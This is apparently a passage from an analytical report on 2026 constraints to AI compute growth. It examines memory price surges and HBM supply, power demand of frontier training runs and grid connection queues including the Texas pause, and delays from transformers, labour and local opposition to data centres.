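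By early 2026 the shortage had spread from HBM to all DRAM. Bulk buyers negotiate contract prices with the makers, usually for a quarter at a time. The table below uses TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. The figures come from TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026), Tom's Hardware, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The last column compounds the quarterly rises.

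| Quarter of 2026 | Rise on the previous quarter | Price relative to Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90–95% | 1.9–2.0x |
| Second | 58–63% | 3.0–3.2x |
| Third | 13–18% | 3.4–3.8x |
| Fourth | 10–15% | 3.7–4.3x |

These are forecasts that TrendForce made before or during each quarter, and its figures do not all agree. *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, an October report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, cites much larger TrendForce figures, with rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. Industry revenue fits the table better. DRAM sales were $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). They reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 3.6-fold increase in nine months, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.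 Most of that increase must have come from prices, because factories cannot expand output nearly that fast.

The increases slowed late in the year partly because nearly half of purchases fell under long-term agreements that cap the price. PC and phone makers also could not afford to pay more.

Server makers passed the cost on, sometimes after the customer had signed. The Financial Times reported in November that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro had asked for up to 45% more on existing orders. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* describes a court case in which a unit of the trading firm XTX Markets claims that it agreed to buy servers from Dell for about $549 million, and that Dell later asked for another $62 million to $70 million. Dell disputes the claims.

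Prices have risen more for servers in which memory makes up more of the cost. Servers with AI chips have gone up by at least 20% to 30%, while memory-heavy servers without them have at least tripled in price, according to TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. Nvidia has told large customers that many of its systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027. Compute per dollar has historically grown by about 30% a year, so a 15% price rise cancels about six months of improvement and a 30% rise cancels a full year.

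In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) made a more extreme forecast, putting memory and flash storage at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total spending rising 50% between the two years. This implies that for every $100 of capital spending in 2026, $53 went to everything else, including processors and buildings, and that this would fall to $48 in 2027. Cloud companies seem unlikely to buy so much more memory and less of the equipment that uses it. TrendForce has since lowered its estimate of 2027 memory sales, so the 68% is probably too high.

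Many buyers cannot get all the memory they order, even at these prices. Sims reported in *AI boom drives record 172% surge in DRAM prices* that in late 2025 cloud companies were receiving about 70% of what they had ordered and equipment makers 30% to 40%. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities expects major customers to get about 70% again in 2027, with demand up 25% and supply up 18%. Those growth rates alone would open a gap of only about 6%, so most of the shortfall must already exist or consist of inflated orders. Buyers have a reason to inflate their orders when they expect to receive only part of them.

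*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This forecast may refer to the supply left for customers without long-term contracts. It can hardly refer to total output, because TrendForce reports that shipments are still growing.

Expensive DRAM also changes the price of HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E, then the newest generation, cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). At a trade ratio of three to one, a wafer of HBM therefore earned at least a third more than a wafer of DDR5. That advantage disappeared when DDR5 prices nearly doubled in early 2026. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* cites TrendForce's finding that a wafer of HBM brought in less than a wafer of server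 DDR5 in the first quarter. Memory makers can now threaten to switch back to DDR5 unless AI companies pay more for HBM.

TrendForce expects the next generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, the 288 gigabytes of memory in a Rubin chip would cost about $7,000 to $12,700, two to almost four times as much as all the components of an H200.

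### Getting more chips from the same memory

Data centres can take memory from other buyers, just as large laboratories can take compute from smaller ones, but both have limits. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. If they took 85% in 2027 and total supply grew 18%, their memory supply would grow about 1.4x (0.85 ÷ 0.70 × 1.18), whereas sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5x a year.

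Compute can still grow faster than memory if each unit of compute uses less memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it uses 77 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. An H200 has the same arithmetic capacity as one H100 but uses 141 gigabytes. Nvidia is reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12 for a future chip, Rubin Ultra. According to IT之家, this would cut the memory in each chip by a third, so the same supply of memory dies could go into 50% more chips. It would also raise the cost per gigabit by 10% to 20%, because fewer memory dies would share the cost of each base die.

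If the report is right, it is some of the best evidence that memory limits the number of chips, because Nvidia would be accepting a worse and less economical design to ship more of them. A count of H100-equivalents ignores memory, so it would not reflect the worse design.

### Why new supply takes years

Memory makers have plenty of money to expand. A new factory costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* says the three large makers could generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026. That would pay for 15 to 20 factories.

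Memory factories take years to build. In December 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. It planned to start building a second factory there in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028, and expected its first New York factory to supply memory from 2030. On an earnings call later in fiscal 2026, Micron blamed the slow pace on long construction times, a shortage of skilled workers, permits and the need for more electricity infrastructure. The first wafers also add little to supply. TrendForce expects factories that open in 2027 to increase production in earnest only in the second half of that year and to contribute substantial output in 2028.

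Memory makers can get more DRAM from existing factories by moving to finer processes that fit more bits on a wafer, or by converting space used to make flash storage. But each new process brings a smaller gain than the last. Micron expected these measures and others to raise the industry's DRAM shipments by only about 20% in 2026.

Chip designers also qualify each new generation of HBM before ordering large quantities, testing samples for speed, heat and reliability in their own packages. A maker that fails can't sell the product to that customer, even if its production lines are working. Epoch AI lists changing qualification dates among the reasons that HBM sales grew unevenly in 2025, including a drop from about $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the first quarter. The delay is not always serious. Micron, for example, began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin systems in March 2026 and has been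 increasing output about twice as fast as it did with the previous generation.

Makers also hold back because they fear building too much. A company that starts a factory now will sell its output at the prices of 2028 or later, and its competitors may open theirs at the same time. Memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the industry as wary of another collapse, and Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. In December 2025, Micron could not meet demand in any part of its market, yet it raised its planned investment for the fiscal year only from $18 billion to $20 billion. Its caution may have been reasonable, but restraint also keeps prices high. Long-term contracts and customers' offers to finance factories should make expansion less risky for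 makers, since buyers then bear part of the loss if demand falls.

### When the shortage could end

Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030, according to TechRadar. Micron has warned that supply will be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. These companies know their own construction plans best, but they also profit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts at high prices. Jason Chen, head of the PC maker Acer, has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

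TrendForce now expects earlier relief. In its main scenario, DRAM contract prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In its pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. The brokerage GF Securities expects the price to fall from $16 to $8 per gigabyte in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*.

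DRAM would still be very expensive if prices levelled off. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts from mid-November imply a rise of 8% to 31% over 2027, which would leave DRAM at about four to six times its late-2025 price. Even if the price then halved, it would be at least twice what it was in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about 2028 and after, because nearly everyone expects DRAM to stay scarce for most of 2027. That includes TrendForce, which in November cut its estimate of 2027 DRAM sales to $1.15 trillion but still described supply as tight, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026).

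TrendForce's forecasting record is a reason for caution about 2028. In October 2025 it expected HBM prices to fall in 2026, but by the end of the year Samsung and SK Hynix had raised their 2026 HBM3E prices by nearly 20%. It also raised its forecast for the increase in DRAM prices in early 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%. As late as July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027.

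Its view has changed since July more because of demand than because of factories. Chinese cloud companies have reduced their orders, the United States has tightened export rules, and voters in the US midterm elections rejected many data centre measures. Nvidia may also lend less to smaller cloud companies. In the pessimistic scenario, memory gets cheaper because companies buy fewer servers. Falling prices would be a good sign for compute growth only if they came from the new factories, which will add little supply before 2028.

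## Electricity supply

Once manufacturers have enough memory to build more AI chips, the chips' owners need electricity to run them. Even the largest training runs use little energy compared with what a national grid supplies, but they use it at one or a few sites, day and night for months. Utilities can often generate that much energy long before they can deliver it to a new site.

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1 GW site uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) every hour, and 1,000 GWh is one terawatt-hour (TWh).

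### How much power a training run draws

A watt is one joule per second, so the power of a training run follows from its compute:

P = C ÷ (e × u × T)

C is the training compute in FLOP, e is the number of FLOP the hardware can do per joule at full speed, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds.

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the 4 × 10²⁶ that EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives for xAI's model Grok 3. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit, which wrote the white paper with Epoch AI.) Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and uses 1,400 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling. That is 7.14 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. If the chips reach 40% of their full speed and the run takes 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, then

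P = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (7.14 × 10¹¹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 203 million watts

The run needs about 145,000 chips and 203 MW. This assumes the chips draw full power even though they do only 40% of the computation they could. In practice they may draw somewhat less, but the site must still be able to supply the peak.

Better chips and longer runs both lower the figure. EPRI estimates that Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more computing per joule than the H100.

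| Training run | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 203 MW |
| With 62% more FLOP per joule | 125 MW |
| In 150 days instead of 100 | 135 MW |
| With both changes | 83 MW |
| With both changes and four times the compute | 333 MW |

A longer run lowers the power needed but not the energy, which is 486 GWh for the original run whether it takes 100 days or 150. More efficient chips reduce power and energy. The power of frontier runs has kept rising anyway because one year's growth in training compute at the historical rate outweighs both improvements, as the last row shows.

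### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew about 22 MW, and xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in a Memphis data centre with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. To project this growth, EPRI and Epoch AI turned the formula above into growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

Compute is growing 4x a year, while runs are getting 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient each year, so the power they need grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.40), or about 2.3x a year. The measured trend from 2018 to 2025 was 2.2x a year.

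For the years to 2030, they assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2x a year and that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52%. The higher figure includes a switch to 8-bit arithmetic in training. They expected training runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer may finish with a model built on outdated methods. A shorter run needs more chips at once to do the same work, so the slower growth in duration raises the power forecast.

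These assumptions give growth of 2.3x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI concluded from these rates and the historical trend of 2.2x that the largest training run in 2030 would probably draw 4 to 16 GW. Even 4 GW is twice the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The range depends heavily on the starting power. Starting from about 80 MW, five years of growth at 2.2x and 2.9x a year gives 4 and 16 GW, which suggests that the forecast starts from the trend line, with xAI's cluster ahead of it. Starting from 150 MW, the same rates would give about 8 to 31 GW.

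A more serious weakness is that the three growth rates may depend on each other. A developer that can't extend its training runs might accept slower growth in compute instead of building a larger cluster, which would make the upper end of the range too high. EPRI discusses this problem, which is partly why the forecast also includes the simple historical trend.

The forecast also covers only demand, not whether anyone could supply that much power. An earlier Epoch AI study examined supply and found that training compute could grow 4x a year through 2030, with the largest run needing over 5 GW. That supports the lower part of the forecast's range but not 16 GW.

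### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. This total includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50%. In April 2026, the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. It raised that projection to 1,000 TWh in its annual outlook in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

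These amounts are small compared with the world's total electricity use. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to use 30,700 TWh in 2027, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That expected two-year increase is about four times what data centres will add in five years. The training run in the example would have used 0.1% of the electricity that data centres consumed in 2025.

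Capacity is a better measure of what builders have to connect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* cites IEA figures of 120 GW of data centre capacity today and another 120 GW by the end of the decade, with three-quarters of the addition for AI. If 240 GW of data centres use 1,000 TWh in a year, they draw 114 GW on average, less than half their capacity. Some of the unused capacity is for servers that the owners have yet to install.

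In April the IEA projected that electricity use at AI-focused data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. If chips do 33% to 52% more computing per joule each year, as EPRI assumed, the compute in operation would grow 1.7x to 1.9x a year, compared with 2.5x for recent chip sales.

But 2025 does not fit those efficiency rates. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half, so compute per unit of electricity doubled. Some of the new chips were not yet running, and many were the more efficient Blackwell models. If the ratio kept doubling every year, the IEA's projection would allow compute to keep growing 2.5x a year. That seems optimistic, because the idle chips will use electricity once companies switch them on.

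### Why a region with plenty of energy can lack power

Grid operators have to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, when air conditioners or heaters are all running. Suppose a region can deliver 10 GW, and its demand averages 6 GW but reaches 9.5 GW on a few hot afternoons. Over a year, it could supply 35 TWh more than it does, and a data centre drawing a steady 1 GW would use only 9 TWh of that. But the region would be 0.5 GW short on the hottest afternoons. To guarantee power to the data centre at every hour, the operator would have to add capacity first.

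Transmission can limit supply even where there are enough power stations. The lines and transformers near a site may be full while a wind farm 300 kilometres away has electricity to spare. The IEA estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

A data centre developer applies for a grid connection, and the grid operator studies how the new load would affect the network at peak demand and which upgrades it would require. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for connections, according to IEA figures reported by Infobae. An application costs little compared with a data centre, so developers may apply in several places for one project and build wherever they get power first. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres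 could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *iea warns ai data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

Speculative requests slow down serious ones because the operator can't tell which projects will drop out, and each withdrawal may change the upgrades the remaining projects need.

### The Texas pause

Texas had the most extreme queue. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, for over 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility regulator, had said in June that much of the load would never arrive.

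Texas had been trying to reduce the number of projects waiting for grid connections. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose any duplicate requests in Texas, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. ERCOT also planned to study large projects together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Most projects in that group had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A speculator with a 1 GW request would have to post $50 million, which is under 0.3% of what a developer would spend on chips to fill the site with H100s at $25,000 each.

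On 3 August, before ERCOT had sorted the applicants, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre project in the queue and a pause in connections until it was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers financing, ownership, power and water use, and effects on neighbours. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

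ERCOT sorted the projects provisionally in September. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results:

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Base load, the top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

ERCOT excluded 61% of the requested capacity, though some of those projects may be real but too early in development. The top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, so even without the least credible requests, Texas would have far more than it could connect quickly.

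The pause has only partly ended. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and the first appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that the audit was complete, but ERCOT had only finished collecting information about effects on communities. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public notice that the pause on grid connections had ended.

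ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the regulator on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Another pause may follow regardless of the audit's findings, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the November election, has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January.

The pause was a political decision, so it is weak evidence that Texas had physically run out of power. The effect on a developer is similar to that of a physical shortage, because paying more would not have brought a connection any sooner. At $2 per chip-hour, the 145,000 chips in the earlier example would rent for about $7 million a day, so four months without power would cost their owner about $850 million in lost rent.

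Governor Abbott's order pausing data center interconnections in Texas might not apply to sites that rely entirely on their own generators, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

### Ways round the grid

On-site gas plants are the most developed alternative, but a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. The IEA estimates that developers have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. The 203 MW training run would therefore need 263 to 344 MW of generators. At an illustrative $2,500 per kilowatt, they would cost about $660 million to $860 million, excluding fuel. Many developers would pay this because it is around a fifth of the price of the chips and no more than the rental income lost in a delay as long as the Texas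 one.

Turbines are hard to get. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the wait is now about five years, according to IEA figures cited in currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. With that wait, a turbine ordered today would arrive at the end of 2031. Some developers use adapted jet engines instead, but Tom's Hardware reports that these are also scarce, partly because of a shortage of turbine blades.

Far more gas plant capacity is planned than is under construction. The newsletter puts proposed on-site capacity at 70 GW, with only 5.6 GW under construction. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reported that a later IEA count found about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to US data centres. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. That would cover 13% to 23% of the expected growth in data centre capacity and leave most new sites dependent on the grid.

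Batteries smooth out sudden changes in a data centre's load, though they don't generate electricity. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, so the load can change sharply. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* describes an IEA example in which part of a data centre went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Gas turbines can't respond that fast, so even a site with its own power plant needs batteries or similar equipment.

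Larger batteries can also power a site through a few hours of peak demand. Running the 203 MW example for four hours takes about 810 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost roughly $200 million at an illustrative $250 per kilowatt-hour. Supplying the whole 100-day run would take 600 times as much storage. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Builders can usually install batteries faster than a power plant, but they still need a source of electricity to charge the batteries.

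A data centre can also use less power when the grid is busiest. In the region with 10 GW of capacity, the new 1 GW site could connect without new power stations if it halved its consumption on the hottest afternoons. The IEA recommends offering these sites faster, "non-firm" connections, which the grid operator may restrict at busy times. The waiting time then depends mostly on local wiring and regulators, and the main drawback is lost computing time. If the 203 MW site shut down for 100 hours a year, it would lose 1.1% of its chip time, worth about $29 million.

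Flexible operation suits training better than inference, because a developer can save a training run's progress and resume it later, while customers want answers immediately. The benefit also disappears if local power lines are full at all hours. In 2025 the IEA called flexible operation underexplored, so estimates of its potential are uncertain.

Nuclear contracts are mostly plans to supply power in the 2030s. Data centre companies have agreed to buy power from about 45 GW of small modular reactors, according to the same newsletter. Few such reactors operate anywhere, and a contract does not guarantee that a plant will be finished on time. Contracts with existing nuclear plants can start sooner, but they add to the region's electricity only if the plant would otherwise close or produce less.

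A high electricity price would not deter the buyers. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the example run costs $39 million, while renting the chips costs about $690 million. A nuclear contract at twice that price would make the run about 6% more expensive.

### Is power the binding constraint?

These costs are the best argument that power is expensive but obtainable. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of compute that AI companies can outbid almost any other customer and can afford generators that would be too expensive for a steelworks. They have also been getting power quickly. The capacity of the 93 large AI data centres that the IEA tracks by satellite grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, or about threefold a year. This is potential capacity inferred from images, so some of it may not have been in use, but it grew at least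 as fast as sales of AI chips.

The contrary argument is that spending more adds little power in the short term. Higher bids raise turbine prices and determine who gets the turbines that factories can make this year, but they add few new ones until the factories expand. They don't shorten transmission projects by much either. For a company that needs several gigawatts at a new site by 2028, power may well be the binding constraint even if it has unlimited money.

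For the industry as a whole in 2026, there is stronger evidence that memory was the main constraint than that power was. Even the largest buyers could not get all the memory they wanted. If power were scarcer than chips, finished chips should be piling up unused for lack of electricity. CoreWeave's shrinking installation times suggest that this is not happening, though it is only one company. The IEA expects power equipment, advanced packaging and memory chips all to stay short for years, according to a passage from its November outlook quoted by Asianet Newsable, although Tom's Hardware presented the outlook as showing that grids, not chips, were the real bottleneck.

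Electricity could become a tighter limit than memory around 2028, when new memory factories should start producing in quantity. Many of the turbines and transmission lines ordered in 2026 will not be working by then. Companies that already have large sites connected to power would then have an advantage that competitors could not quickly buy.

A data center that can't get more power can still increase its compute by replacing H100s with more energy-efficient B200s. But each B200 has more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the switch increases demand for memory.

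## Construction, equipment and local consent

A company can put better chips into its existing sites, but to multiply its compute it also has to build new sites. Construction is slow even for companies with plenty of money, because a data centre can't open until its last essential part arrives, and some parts take longer to deliver than the building takes to put up.

### From land to a running cluster

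A developer first buys a site, or an option on one, and applies for permits and a grid connection. Once it has the permits, contractors clear the land, pour the foundations and put up the building. Electricians install the equipment that brings in and distributes power, while other crews install the cooling. After testing these systems, the operator installs racks of chips, connects them with networking equipment and checks that they work together.

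Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) estimates that a typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives a typical time of 12 to 18 months.

Many of the steps can overlap. A developer can order equipment before it has permits, and on a large campus, chips in the first building can start work while contractors finish the others. Suppose permits take 9 months, the building takes 12, and final installation and testing take 6. The site also needs a large transformer, which takes 30 months to arrive. The opening date then depends mostly on when the developer orders the transformer:

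| Transformer ordered | Months from land purchase to running cluster |
|---|---|
| When the permits arrive | 45 |
| When the developer buys the land | 36 |
| A year before buying the land | 27 |

In the first two cases, putting up the building faster would save no time. But ordering early means paying for equipment that the site may never get permission to use. A company with many sites can send the transformer to another one, whereas a first-time developer with one project could be stuck with it. First-time developers are behind almost half of the planned US capacity, according to a Bloomberg column quoted in The Week's *Data centers*.

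The delay a late part causes depends on how much of the site relies on it. A missing rack delays only its own chips, a missing cooling unit may delay one hall, and a missing main transformer leaves the whole site without grid power. When a site needs many essential parts, delays are likely even if each supplier is reliable. If it needs ten deliveries and each independently has a 95% chance of being on time, the chance that all ten are on time is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

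### Transformers, switchgear and cooling

Power transformers lower the voltage of the electricity arriving from the transmission network. Switchgear contains the breakers and switches that protect and disconnect circuits. A site with its own power plant may also need step-up transformers, which raise the generators' voltage. The table compares mid-2025 averages from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) with 2026 figures from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* and a summary of Rystad's research in Power Peak Digest.

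| Equipment | Delivery time, mid-2025 | Delivery time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up transformers | 143 weeks | no separate figure |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 24–32 weeks for standard medium-voltage systems |

Delivery may have become faster, but the two firms probably measured different mixes of equipment, and other estimates are longer. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. The investment firm Bernstein estimates 80 to 100 weeks for high-voltage transformers and switchgear, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise*. A newer Wood Mackenzie analysis, summarised by the American Public Power Association, gives 18 to 36 months for critical electrical equipment in general.

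The waits are long because demand grew faster than factory capacity. US demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025. Power Magazine reports that Wood Mackenzie estimated a 30% shortfall of power transformers in 2025, but only 10% for the smaller distribution transformers, which have become easier to get. Rystad expects factories with nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer capacity to open in 2026, more of it in the United States than in any other country. (A gigavolt-ampere of transformers can carry roughly a gigawatt.) That should help, though data centres will have to share the output with power stations and the rest of the grid.

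Some manufacturers have asked for 20% more on year-old orders to keep to the delivery date, and hyperscalers pay it. They have good reason to, since the 203 MW cluster in the earlier example would lose about $7 million in rent for each idle day. But as with turbines, higher bids mostly affect which customer is supplied first.

Wood Mackenzie expects the largest data centre companies to need six times as many switchgear units in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 1.4x a year. If chips also do 33% to 52% more computing per joule each year, the compute this equipment could support would grow 1.9x to 2.2x a year, compared with 2.5x for recent chip sales. This is a forecast of demand, so it doesn't show how much suppliers could deliver.

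The evidence on cooling and networking is thinner. Bernstein counts liquid-cooling equipment among the bottlenecks, but Asianet Newsable's article gives no delivery time for it. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that about 50 large makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment had raised their capital spending by only half since 2024, while five hyperscalers had tripled theirs to more than $750 billion. The comparison suggests that supplies will stay tight, but it is weak evidence about cooling or networking in particular, because chipmakers spend far more on factories than pump makers do.

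Trade disputes and the war in the Gulf could make deliveries slower still. In mid-2025 Wood Mackenzie expected new tariffs to lengthen waits for step-up transformers, although the average wait had just fallen slightly. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the war was raising energy prices, which could increase opposition to data centres. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) pointed in April to stalled US–China trade talks and the conflict with Iran, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel advises companies to agree in their contracts who bears the cost of tariffs, export controls and war. Both discuss risks that had yet to materialise, and neither is evidence that gases, materials or freight for AI hardware have run short.

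### Skilled labour

Goldman Sachs lists labour shortages and supply chain problems as the most common causes of delay. In CNN's *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, 2026), Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh says some clients build around the clock but can do nothing if existing projects have taken all the workers. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Fortune (2026) that he also expected large shortages in the energy sector, which has to supply the data centres.

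The American Edge Project, which campaigns for data centres, says the United States would need another 500,000 electricians, 300,000 welders and 550,000 plumbers to build the proposed projects on time. This estimate is an unreliable guide to how many workers the country will need, because developers will never build many of those projects. The research company Aterio counted 3,969 planned US data centres, of which only 802 were under construction in August 2026.

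Labour is probably a less rigid limit than transformers, because builders can attract workers from other industries and regions by paying more. But the labour limit won't disappear quickly, since an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. US spending on data centre construction in June 2026 was 46% higher than a year earlier, so the industry is finding enough workers to grow fast, even if it can't find enough to meet its schedules.

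### Permits and local opposition

Residents object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills, water, noise and land use. In a Gallup poll that CNN's Goldman cites, 71% of Americans opposed data centres. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026).

Local opposition, moratoria and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of US data center projects in 2025, according to the most widely quoted estimate. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* reached that figure by adding up the projects' publicly disclosed values, though the same page also gives the total as $152 billion. The figure doesn't measure lost investment, because it combines projects that opponents stopped for good with those they only delayed. Developers may also have moved some of the blocked projects elsewhere. The total leaves out projects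 whose value wasn't disclosed.

Opposition has grown since. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, almost as much as in all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of the year.

In April, Maine's legislature voted to stop construction of data centres above 20 MW until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. The threshold was low for AI, since the cluster that trained GPT-4 drew about 22 MW. By August, New York and Texas had imposed temporary pauses.

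Goldman Sachs says bans are still a smaller obstacle than ordinary permits. The Week reports that, outside the states with bans, Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and permit delays have left a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. A company with several possible sites can build elsewhere, so local refusals reduce total construction by less than the number of blocked projects suggests. Statewide rules are harder to avoid, especially if neighbouring states copy them.

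### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45 GW campus in New Mexico with Oracle as its main tenant, shows how one refusal can threaten a very large site. Its planned capacity is greater than that of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 combined. In April 2026 the developers replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators in the original plan with fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The public review of the new plan opened around the start of June, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026).

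Fuel cells avoid the wait for turbines but still need gas. The state land commissioner twice rejected the route of the pipeline that would supply the gas, citing water use and emissions. The pipeline company then moved the expected date from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, as The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reported.

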